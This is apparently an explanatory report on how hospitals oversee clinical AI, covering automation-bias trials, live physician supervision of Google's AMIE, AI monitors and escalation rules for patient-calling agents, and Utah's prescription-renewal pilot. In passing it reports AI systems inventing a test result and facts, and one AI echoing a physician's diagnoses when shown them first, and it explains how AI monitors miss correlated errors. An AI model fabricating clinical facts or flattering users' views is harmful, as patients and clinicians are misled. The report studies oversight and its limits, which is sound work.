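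Trends over time are also hard to interpret. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports how often nurses revised AI-drafted handovers in late 2024. At one hospital, the revision rate on the night shift fell from 80% in October to about 60% in the next two months, while the day-shift rate rose from 51% to about 62%. The night-shift drop could mean that nurses were paying less attention or that the drafts had improved.

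### When the AI's diagnosis is wrong

In two randomized trials, researchers gave clinicians wrong diagnostic advice on purpose. Weighing advice and approving a finished draft are different tasks, but both require the clinician to notice when a plausible answer is wrong.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran the more recent trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and published it in NEJM AI. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult answers from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the answers to three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

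*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies that pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, and cited a muscle test result that the physicians had never received. A physician who checked the answer against the case could have spotted the invented test.

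Physicians offered accurate AI advice averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, and those offered some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The 73.3% average includes the three cases with sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those cases, it averaged about 62% on the three cases with wrong advice. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may be larger, because consulting the AI was optional and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

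The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough. As Bihorac points out, it can't show how much the course helped, because everyone took it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than no advice.

An older trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), does have such a baseline. It recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they got 73.0% right. The AI was a model that analyzed chest X-rays, not a chatbot.

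| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still followed its predictions. The 2.3-point improvement from showing heatmaps with biased predictions could have been due to chance.

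Wrong advice lowered accuracy much more than good advice raised it. By these averages, AI without explanations makes clinicians less accurate once more than about one in five predictions is biased, since 2.9 divided by the sum of 2.9 and 11.3 is 0.20. A model with fewer biased predictions can raise average accuracy and still lead clinicians into errors they would not have made alone.

### A check or a signature

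The strongest practical argument for approval is that it stops some errors before they reach the patient. Even the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation caught about a third of the errors. Approval also gives the patient a named person who is responsible for the message or order. Timothy Burdick, a physician on a Dartmouth research team that studied AI-drafted messages, told Today's Hospitalist that physician oversight will always be necessary, however good the drafts become.

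But a doctor can be held responsible for a draft without having real control over what it says. Zane's remark about liability suggests that hospitals require the click partly to establish who is responsible for a mistake, and a click does that whether or not anyone has read the draft. The doctor who signs then takes the blame for an error that most colleagues would also have missed, and the hospital may feel safe enough to neglect its other checks.

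Hospitals buy these tools to save clinicians time, and thorough review uses up much of the time saved. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that nearly all message drafts in real-world pilots needed edits and that measured time savings were inconsistent. In one study in Hu and colleagues' review, doctors with AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. At Stanford, the median time spent on a discharge summary fell from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Burdick's team analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). Burdick thinks a doctor who has to change 75% of a draft might be better off writing the message from scratch.

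If careful review saves so little time, a busy clinician can save more only by reviewing less carefully. A hospital that cuts staff or adds patients because it expects the AI to save time would add to the pressure to do so. Some clinicians feel better with the tools even when they save no time. Stanford's doctors reported less burnout, and so did clinicians in one of the message pilots. Part of this relief may come from thinking less about each message, which also lets errors through.

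Approving every case may therefore be no safer than relying on exception alerts. In the invented example at the start, alerts flagged 16 of the agent's 20 serious errors. A clinician who read all 1,000 cases but caught only a third of the errors would stop about 7. However, the example assumed that the alerts were that good, and few hospitals could assume this of a real agent. Approval still seems the better default for orders and clinical advice, provided the hospital measures how well its clinicians review.

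### Remedies with trial evidence

A warning light for each case is the most promising remedy so far. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Pakistani design with 72 physicians and a newer version of ChatGPT. Half saw only the AI's advice. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and a red, yellow or green light for each case. Three other language models from different families produced the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

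The trial tested the cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. The lights probably mattered more, because only they could show a physician which of the six answers to doubt. But they work only if the other models don't make the same mistake, and a wrong green light could be worse than no light. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, a green light did not guarantee that treatment was safe.

Explanations of AI answers have had mixed results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. But when GPT-4 was wrong, they followed it about 30% of the time, about as often as radiologists who saw only its answer. The reasoning probably helped them accept correct answers more than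 it helped them reject wrong ones. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses were about as accurate as those without AI, and they followed a wrong top answer in 63% to 80% of cases. Doctors are used to such lists and may have trusted them too readily.

Clinicians could also commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's. Bihorac, who teaches AI in medicine, describes two trials that give this idea little support. In one with 70 US physicians, reasoning scores averaged 82% when the physician went first and 85% when the AI did, which was not a statistically significant difference. In the other, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while the AI became less and less reliable, and recording their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy.

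In the trial with 70 physicians, the AI also often repeated the physician's diagnoses if it saw them first. Its answer included all three diagnoses on the physician's list in 48% of the exchanges examined, compared with 3% when it answered first. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore not tell the AI their own diagnoses before it answers.

### Reading time, planted errors and second reads

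Hospitals can easily measure reading time because electronic health records already log when staff open and sign documents. At 240 words a minute, a 200-word draft takes 50 seconds to read, so a doctor who approves it after five seconds can't have read it all. Reading time can identify the worst approvals, but it can't show that the others were careful, since a draft may stay open while the doctor answers the phone. If the hospital sets a minimum time, people will learn to wait that long before signing.

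Taylor and colleagues propose a related measure, the share of notes that doctors edit heavily or not at all, which a hospital could track over time to spot changes in vigilance. Biro and colleagues' results suggest treating a change in this share as a prompt to investigate, since many doctors edited the faulty drafts without fixing the errors.

Planted errors measure more directly whether clinicians catch mistakes. Studies by Biro and colleagues and by Qazi and colleagues each tested doctors this way once, but did not examine whether regular tests keep clinicians alert. A hospital could add an occasional faulty draft to a clinician's queue during routine work. If the clinician approved it, the software would have to stop it from reaching a patient and promptly supply a correct draft.

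A hospital should be cautious about judging individual clinicians by how many planted errors they catch. If a doctor catches 5 of 10, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If a whole department catches a third of 200 planted errors, the margin is about 6.5 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to tell whether review is working and whether it gets worse.

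In a blinded second read, another clinician checks the case without knowing what the first one decided or whether an AI wrote the text. Blinding matters because people relax when they know a colleague has already approved something, as the nurse in San Francisco did with the 39 tablets. Researchers use blinded reviewers to score trials, including both trials by Qazi and colleagues. This shows that the method works for measurement, but not that it prevents harm in daily practice. Reading every reply twice would cancel out any time saved. Rereading 5% of replies would take far less time, and reviewers could concentrate on messages that mention symptoms such as chest pain or trouble breathing.

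Software could also do some of this checking. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes a system that compares a reply with similar past messages from the same institution and checks it for listed types of error before it is sent. The paper criticizes hospitals' usual measure, how much drafts are edited, as superficial. It adds that omissions are especially hard to catch because a busy clinician has to think beyond the patient's question. A check for missing warnings would have been useful in Biro and colleagues' simulation, where 15 of the 20 doctors missed the child's ketoacidosis.

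## A doctor watching live as an AI interviews patients

A message or an order can wait for a clinician's approval, but a conversation would stall if a doctor had to approve every question before the patient saw it. A hospital can instead let the AI talk freely while a doctor watches, ready to stop it. The clearest documented example is *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), which tested Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a research system that interviews patients by text chat. The study ran from April to November 2025 with 100 outpatients at Healthcare Associates, a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study, and many of the researchers work for Google.

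### Seven physicians and a shared screen

Each patient had an urgent care appointment, which at this clinic means a visit for a new problem that isn't an emergency. Up to five days beforehand, the patient chatted remotely with AMIE. It asked about symptoms and medical history, summarized the patient's answers, and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. It also suggested next steps if the patient asked. No one approved AMIE's replies before the patient read them. This puts the chat closer to A3 than to A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, although AMIE could not order anything.

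A physician watched every chat over a video call in which the patient shared their screen. Seven board-certified internists did this work. The supervisor's camera and microphone were off during the chat, but the patient knew that someone was watching. The supervisors' training told them to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- The supervisor had an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else.
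- The interaction with the AI caused the patient significant emotional distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
- The patient asked to end the session.

The criterion about clinical harm leaves the most to the supervisor's judgment. Brodeur and colleagues kept the criteria flexible so that many kinds of problem could count.

Right after the chat, the supervisor debriefed the patient on the same call to address concerns and correct any errors or invented facts. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment and read the transcripts to check that the supervision was working. They did not change the protocol.

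### What the supervisors corrected

No supervisor stopped a conversation, but on three occasions a supervisor spoke to the patient about the chat, during it or at the end. In one case, the supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. In another, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE, which had described the patient's past operation as upcoming.

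Brodeur and colleagues describe only one factual error from the debriefs, the surgery date, and their main results include no count of errors or invented facts. The supervisors filled in a survey after each chat, but it covered safety interruptions.

The two remarks about emergencies matter more than the wrong date. In both cases, the physician thought the conversation had left something important unclear. One could call that a potential for clinical harm, but the supervisor could deal with it in a sentence or two without ending the chat. The number of stops therefore leaves out the supervisors' most useful work. Google's summary of the study, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam's *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (2026), presents the absence of stops as evidence of safety and doesn't mention the three remarks.

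A wrong list of diagnoses was not in itself a reason to stop the interview either. Eight weeks after each appointment, physicians used the patient's record to determine the final diagnosis. AMIE had listed it, or something very close, in 88 of 98 cases, so the other 10 patients had read a list without it. Each of them then saw a clinician who had access to their records, so the omission did not necessarily cause harm. But AMIE's confidence in its diagnosis rose during the conversation whether or not the diagnosis was right. A rule that alerted a doctor only when AMIE's confidence was low would probably have missed many of these cases.

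It is also unclear how many errors the supervisors overlooked. Eight physicians later rated the transcripts. Three read each chat, and none rated a chat they had supervised. No chat got a poor median score for the accuracy of AMIE's explanations. That is reassuring, but a median can hide an error that only one of the three readers noticed. Biro and colleagues planted errors in message drafts, but nobody did so in these chats, so the share of errors that supervisors caught cannot be calculated.

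The appointment was a further check, since the clinician was supposed to get the transcript and a summary beforehand. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read either. Research staff had to email the transcripts because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's electronic health record. Better software could probably prevent much of this failure.

### How much 100 conversations can rule out

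No stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, by the rule of three. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period, so a 3% rate would have meant about 44 stops if AMIE had interviewed a similar patient before each one. The true rate may be far lower, but 100 conversations are too few to show that.

Even the 3% bound applies only to patients like those in the study, who were an easier group than a clinic would normally see. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded patients with a known pregnancy or mental health complaints. Participants also had to be existing adult patients of the clinic, have English as their primary language and be able to use a laptop or desktop computer. Only 39% gave their age as 50 or older, whereas people over 60 made more than half of all urgent care visits.

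Researchers checked every participant, but two of the 114 people who started a chat still turned out to want help with something other than the problem they had booked for. One concern was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, so both patients left the study. Neither case counted as a safety stop. The other 12 unfinished chats involved technical failures or departures from the study protocol. An agent in ordinary use would also meet patients like these two, perhaps with nobody watching to notice.

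No patient in the study was sent to emergency care, so the study doesn't show how safely AMIE would handle a real emergency. Brodeur and colleagues also suspect that being watched made patients less likely to confront AMIE with claims they had found online. Such claims can push language models into unsafe answers.

### The cost in physician time

Live supervision occupies one physician per conversation. Brodeur and colleagues call it "resource intensive" but also a possible gold standard for checking what an AI tells patients. If a chat and its debrief together took 30 minutes (an assumption, not a figure from the study), supervising a chat before each of the 1,452 visits would take 726 hours, or about 21 hours a week. The clinic would need roughly half a full-time physician to supervise, in addition to the clinicians who see the patients, and that physician could interview the patients personally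 in the same time.

That expense is reasonable in a first study with real patients, but a clinic seems unlikely to pay it routinely. People may also be poorly suited to the work. The five supervisors interviewed, out of seven, said they mostly just observed once a chat was under way, though some patients needed help logging in and sharing their screens. This is a good sign for AMIE, but each supervisor watched only about 14 completed chats on average, too few to show how much attention would fade over several hundred.

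A clinic could save time by having one physician watch several chats at once, or only a random sample of chats. Either way, the physician might miss a patient who needs to be told when to go to the emergency department. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a looser arrangement at the telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate every reply from the chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues object that this still limits the service to the hours when enough clinicians are available.

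### Advice that waits for a physician

Their alternative, developed at Google, is guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of AMIE that can interview patients with nobody watching. It may ask questions, but it may not give the patient an individual diagnosis or recommend individual tests or treatment. A second AI agent checks each reply for such advice and rewrites it if necessary. After the interview, the system writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

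The advice therefore needs approval before release, but the interview runs unsupervised. Approval should stop some wrong diagnoses from reaching patients, but it does little for a patient who needs help at once. The second agent screens the AI's replies for medical advice but doesn't screen the patient's replies for signs of an emergency. If a patient mentions chest pain, how quickly they get help depends largely on how soon a physician opens the case.

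Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in a simulation with 60 invented cases. An actor played each patient in three text chats, one with g-AMIE, one with an early-career primary care doctor, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice, and they wrote their own notes and draft messages. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the drafts without knowing whether an AI or a person had done the interview. Another 19 doctors rated the results.

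| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Messages accepted by the reviewer, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Favorable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Cases in which the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

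g-AMIE mostly followed the ban on giving advice. Raters found no interviews in which it definitely broke the ban, and the doubtful cases were mild, such as suggesting that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. But only one person rated each interview for this, and people often disagree about what counts as individual advice.

g-AMIE's better ratings don't prove that it is a better interviewer than a clinician. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, warn against that conclusion because the clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working. Doctors normally explain what they think as they go along, and few are used to taking a full history by text.

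The reviewers' edits are more relevant to oversight, but they helped surprisingly little. They improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The raters also thought reviewers had failed to edit g-AMIE's message properly in 43% of cases. A hospital couldn't detect these problems from the 93.3% acceptance rate alone.

There are several possible reasons. g-AMIE's diagnoses were good to begin with, so edits could worsen them more than improve them. The reviewers had no training in the task and may have disagreed with the raters about what a note should contain. Some useful edits, such as advice on when to seek urgent help, may not have affected the diagnosis scores. And 60 cases are too few to show whether review prevents rare disasters, which is one of the main reasons to have it.

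Reviewers did better with invented facts. g-AMIE's rate of invented facts was 12.5%, similar to the rate at which the clinicians misremembered what patients had told them. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore judged gallbladder inflammation less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently could correct such errors, whereas the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed most of the planted errors. Having the transcript next to the note may have helped g-AMIE's reviewers. But Vedadi and colleagues based their finding on reading through examples, not on a measured catch rate, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

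Delayed review took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. The saving might be smaller compared with a phone call or an office visit, since typing slows text consultations.

In interviews, seven of the reviewers also described the editing as mentally demanding. g-AMIE's notes were long, and the reviewers felt they had to revise them for different readers, including the patient, other clinicians and the billing office. They also wanted options beyond sending the message or requesting a follow-up, such as phoning the patient or calling an ambulance. A hospital that adopted delayed review would need to provide those options and limit how many cases a physician reviews in one sitting.

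### Supervision in Google's later work

Google has since published more on AMIE, but little of it concerns supervision. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, tested how well AMIE manages an illness over several visits. The study compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors and used patient actors, according to *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health conditions* (Schaekermann, 2026). The paper's supplement repeats the finding that no supervisor stopped a chat in Boston, but adds no new evidence about supervision.

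A newer Google system talks with patients by audio and video, while a second AI module monitors the conversation to keep it within safe limits. *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026) reports a simulation with 20 invented cases in which physicians did better than the AI overall and were particularly good at spotting red flags, the warning signs of serious illness. In the g-AMIE trial, the AI had covered more red flags than the clinicians, who could communicate only by text.

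An AI monitor would cost far less than a watching physician, and it would not get tired. But it might miss the same things as the system it monitors, and the simulation did not test whether it could replace a physician. Two of the three remarks by the Boston supervisors were about possible emergencies, so missed red flags are a serious concern for an agent that nobody watches.

Better evidence may come from a randomized study that Google is running with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, to compare AI with standard practice in virtual care for patients across the country. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced the plan in February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, and Schaekermann wrote in June that the study had started. The announcement doesn't specify whether physicians will watch the conversations live or review them afterward.

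## Agents that call patients or read home monitors and bring in staff

A physician watched every AMIE chat in real time, but an agent that phones patients normally works with no clinician on the line. If a patient mentions chest pain, the hospital finds out only if the agent flags the call or someone later reads the transcript. One such agent, Sofiya at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, phones patients the day before a cardiac catheterization, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart or its blood vessels, often to place a stent.

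### Sofiya's calls and the nurses who check them

Sofiya tells patients when to arrive, where to park and when to stop eating, and asks about their allergies and medications. It may not give advice on medications and refers those questions to nurses, according to *Voice AI Supports Pre-Procedural Cardiac Calls*, a trade summary of the hospital's published study. Annapoorna Kini, who directs the catheterization lab, told Scientific American that Sofiya saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months.

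That figure comes from the hospital itself, but it is consistent with the study. Preparing a patient took an average of 8.9 minutes with Sofiya, compared with an estimated 20 minutes when nurses made the calls. For the 1,431 patients called over six months, that is an estimated saving of about 265 hours, or 220 hours over five months, though it depends on the 20-minute estimate.

Denash Forbes, a nurse at Mount Sinai for 37 years, testified at a New York City Council meeting in November 2025 that nurses must still check the work of Sofiya, the hospital's AI assistant. The hospital also says that a nurse reviews every call and verifies the report before it enters the patient's record. Kini said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Meet Sofiya, Mount Sinai's latest AI assistant* that three people reviewed each call during the first 90 days.

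Nurses also still talk to many of the patients an agent calls. *Utilizing an AI-assisted virtual agent for pre-procedural patient calling* (2026), the Mount Sinai team's abstract, covers 806 calls from January to April 2025. Of these, 295 (37%) needed no callback. Nurses made a short clarifying call after 303, staff took over 98, and 110 were not completed. In the next 90 days, the share that needed no callback rose to 42.6%.

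The nurses' review can correct a wrong instruction before the patient arrives. In the first phase, Sofiya gave six wrong or unsupported answers, including a wrong callback number, that led to incomplete calls, and nurses corrected them. That count excludes any wrong answers in calls that patients completed. Review also comes too late for a patient who needs help during the call, so in an emergency the patient depends on Sofiya to recognize the danger. Neither the abstract nor the trade summary reports how often Sofiya failed to hand over a call that needed a nurse, or how long patients waited for a callback.

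### Four ways to decide when to call a human

The simplest method is a fixed rule. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes a system for patients who have recently left the hospital. If a message contains a hard-coded danger sign, such as chest pain, severe bleeding or suicidal thoughts, the system sends the case to a clinician without having the language model write a reply. The rule applies regardless of the model's confidence, but it can miss a danger the patient describes in unexpected words.

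A system can also use the model's confidence. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of models that can answer "I don't know" when a case differs too much from their training data. The hospital then has to decide what the software does with that answer.

Treating a short or incomplete answer as "no problem" can be dangerous. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) tested whether five models could spot frustrated patients in real calls with a clinical voice agent. About 59% of the patients' turns were only one or two words long. Given transcripts, each model flagged only 3 or 4 of 39 frustrated one-word answers. The models mostly gave no judgment on such short answers, which a yes-or-no system counts as calm. Frustration is not an emergency, but a patient in pain may also answer "fine". Dora, an agent that phones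 patients after cataract surgery, handles this more safely. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* reports that Dora treats incomplete information as a possible concern, which leads to more false alarms.

Disagreement among several models is another possible trigger. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model, which checks commercial software that looks for brain bleeds on CT scans. The software advises radiologists and is not an agent. Five other models read the same scan, and the monitor counts how many agree with the commercial one. The monitor doesn't need access to the vendor's code, so a hospital could use it on products that staff can't inspect.

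| | Commercial software right | Commercial software wrong | Total scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agree with it | 1,479 | 138 | 1,617 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 1,302 |
| Total | 2,327 | 592 | 2,919 |

If any disagreement triggered an alert, the monitor would catch 454 of the 592 errors (77%), but it would flag 45% of all scans, and about two-thirds of those alerts would be false. Fang and colleagues therefore set stricter cutoffs. They flagged a reported bleed only if no more than two of the five models agreed with the software, and a "no bleed" result only if none did. False alarms then fell to between 0.1% and 1.4%, depending on the software's answer and how common bleeds were. If only 5% of patients had a bleed, checking the "no bleed" results brought little benefit, because the software was already right 98% of the time.

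No cutoff can catch the 138 errors on which all the models agreed. Most of these scans showed very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled bleeding, so the models probably all failed because the scans were hard. A radiologist who reads every scan may still notice such an error, but an agent working alone has no such backup. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) urges policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring after a hospital starts using their tools. It also points out that uncertainty is only one thing to monitor, since poor images or faulty input data can also cause errors.

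The last method uses a second AI as a reviewer. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) arranges AI agents in up to three tiers, modeled on nurses, physicians and specialists. Each agent rates the risk of a case, gives its confidence in that rating and recommends whether to pass the case up. The next tier can refuse the case. Second-tier agents refused 15% of the cases passed to them, and third-tier agents about 30%. Refusals reduce the higher tiers' work, but they can also suppress a correct warning.

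In the researchers' tests, removing the first tier lowered safety scores the most, and putting the strongest models there worked almost as well as using them in every tier. This makes sense, because a case that the first tier doesn't pass on gets no further review. A hospital that used a cheap model for first screening and saved its best one for difficult cases would be safer if it swapped the two.

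### Requests for a human despite high confidence

In the tiered system, the final agent's confidence was typically higher when the system requested a human than when it didn't. Confidence above 0.90 occurred mostly in cases that the system rated as high or critical risk.

The score measures confidence in the risk rating, so an agent that is sure a patient is in danger should report high confidence and also call a doctor. If a hospital called staff only when confidence fell below a threshold such as 0.80, it would leave many of the most dangerous cases to the agent. The hospital needs one trigger for high risk and another for low confidence, though neither would catch a case that the agent confidently but wrongly rated as low risk.

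Kim, Jeong and colleagues have limited evidence for their view that the pattern is a sign of sophisticated judgment. They tested the system on benchmark questions and written scenarios, not in patient care. In a study with 20 triage scenarios, the system got 8 right (40%) on its own and 12 (60%) after feedback from doctors. The six doctors averaged 51.8% without the system. The doctors agreed moderately on whether each case needed a human, but hardly at all on whether the system had handled the safety risks well. A hospital would have trouble setting an escalation threshold if its doctors disagreed that much.

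### Sentinel and the price of fewer alarms

Sentinel is an agent from AnsibleHealth, a company that monitors chronically ill patients at home. It reads measurements of blood pressure, blood oxygen and weight, looks up the patient's history, and assigns one of four urgency levels. The highest level calls for contact within 60 minutes, the next for contact within 24 hours, and the other two for a later review or no action.

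Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, compared Sentinel with simpler methods on 500 past readings. Three clinicians rated each reading, and the majority decided the correct level. The table covers the 467 readings that had a majority. Clinicians considered 104 of them actionable, meaning they required contact within 24 hours.

| Method | Readings flagged | Actionable readings missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
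|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 250 (53.5%) | 2 of 104 | 148 | 41% |
| Adaptive baseline | 41 (8.8%) | 85 of 104 | 22 | 46% |
| Sentinel | 144 (30.8%) | 12 of 104 | 52 | 64% |

The fixed thresholds missed almost nothing but flagged more than half the readings (55.8% if all 500 are counted). The adaptive baseline compared each reading with the same patient's readings from the previous 30 days, so a high reading looked normal if the patient's blood pressure was always dangerously high. It missed 81.7% of actionable cases.

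Sentinel falls between the two. It would give staff 96 fewer false alarms than the fixed thresholds but miss 10 more actionable readings. The paper estimates that processing 1,000 readings a day would cost about $124,000 a year in AI fees. At that volume, and with the same mix of patients, Sentinel would miss about 26 actionable readings a day, compared with about 4 for the fixed thresholds. Staff would also have to deal with about 300 flagged readings a day, and the $124,000 doesn't cover that work.

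Whether 26 misses a day is acceptable depends on the patients. A slow gain in weight will probably show up again in the next morning's reading, but an emergency may not leave time for another reading. Sentinel gave its top rating to 23 of the 24 emergencies that clinicians identified. It also caught problems that most of the clinicians had overlooked, such as a weight gain of more than 5 kg in about two days, a sign of fluid retention, in an 87-year-old woman who had left the hospital a day earlier. Sentinel rated the reading urgent, and two physicians who later reviewed the case agreed that she needed prompt attention.

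These results come from the company's own retrospective study, and the six clinicians who set the standard co-wrote the paper. Any two of them agreed on a reading's level only about 60% of the time, so some of the Sentinel ratings counted as errors may have been correct. The two physicians reviewed the 17 cases that Sentinel rated at least two levels above the majority, and in the end they judged that none was a false alarm. But they could see Sentinel's reasoning, which may have swayed them. The paper describes no similar review of the 12 actionable readings that Sentinel missed, although those matter more for safety.

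The trade-off can be much worse when the input is a patient's own words. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* tested AI tools on text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. No tool or combination of tools reached 80% on both sensitivity (the share of hazards caught) and specificity (the share of harmless messages left unflagged). For every 1,000 messages, one screening tool missed 12 hazards and flagged 729 messages. Sending clinicians every message flagged by at least two tools cut the misses to 5 but raised the alerts to 878, which is little better than having clinicians read every message.

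### Published results from patient-calling agents

Poursoltan and colleagues at UC San Diego recommend that health systems record missed and delayed escalations when AI talks to patients, because clinicians don't sit in on each conversation. Published results more often cover how many calls patients completed.

*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) gives figures, probably the developer's own, for an agent at WellSpan, a Pennsylvania health system. The agent tried to call 11,000 patients with normal mammogram results. It reached 45.6% and completed a conversation with 24.9%. In *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, a randomized trial in people with an irregular heartbeat, patients completed 226 of 338 AI calls (66.9%). An unfinished call about a normal mammogram does little harm, but an agent that checks on sick patients can't flag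 symptoms they haven't reported to it. The hospital therefore needs a person to follow up with patients the agent fails to reach.

Hospitals also differ in how closely they check the calls. UC San Diego Health's *First-of-Its-Kind AI Voice Tool Redefines GI Procedure Prep* describes an agent that phones patients before a colonoscopy. Staff can review the results and follow up when necessary, whereas Mount Sinai reviews every call. The San Diego agent also gives guidance on medications, which Mount Sinai leaves to nurses.

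Infinitus, a company that sells AI phone agents, uses a second AI to monitor each call for signs of danger. Its *Introducing Clinical Escalations* sets a target of catching at least 95% of the most urgent cases and reports that the system "captured 100% of emergencies" for one customer. It doesn't give the number of emergencies. If there were only ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%. The company also aims to classify each statement within two seconds, but that doesn't include the wait for a nurse to pick up, for which figures are even harder to find than for missed emergencies.

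One week after cataract surgery, the agent in the Dora study identified every patient who needed further care, judged against a regular telephone consultation. At four weeks, in-person examinations found problems in four patients who had no symptoms. Both Dora and the clinician who reviewed the calls had missed all four. Better escalation rules would not have helped, because the patients had nothing to report and the hospital has to examine patients to find problems like these.

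*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* used a random sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how many safety issues flagging had missed in a chatbot that answers questions about Parkinson's disease. An AI reviewer had rated 1,803 of 2,035 conversations as good. Clinicians read 100 of the 1,803 and found critical safety issues in 4 (95% confidence interval, 1.6% to 9.8%). At that rate, about 72 of the 1,803 contained such an issue, whereas the review of flagged conversations confirmed only 5. All four errors involved wrong information about drugs, and in one the chatbot mistook one Parkinson's medication for another.

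The same method would work for calls that an agent should have passed to a nurse. Mount Sinai wouldn't need to draw a sample, because its nurses already review every call and could record each one that Sofiya should have handed over but didn't.

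## Utah's staged review of AI prescription renewals

Mount Sinai's nurses still check every call, but Utah has allowed the company Doctronic to phase out case-by-case review of its AI agent, which renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Under the plan, physicians review the agent's decisions before release at first, then after release, and finally only in samples. The pilot covers outpatient rather than hospital care, but it combines clinician override, alerts on flagged cases and case audits, and Doctronic must report its results to a regulator.

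State and federal laws normally allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah gets around this with a "regulatory sandbox", which lets officials waive laws for companies with promising technology (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The state signed its agreement with Doctronic in October 2025 and announced the service in January 2026.

### How a renewal works

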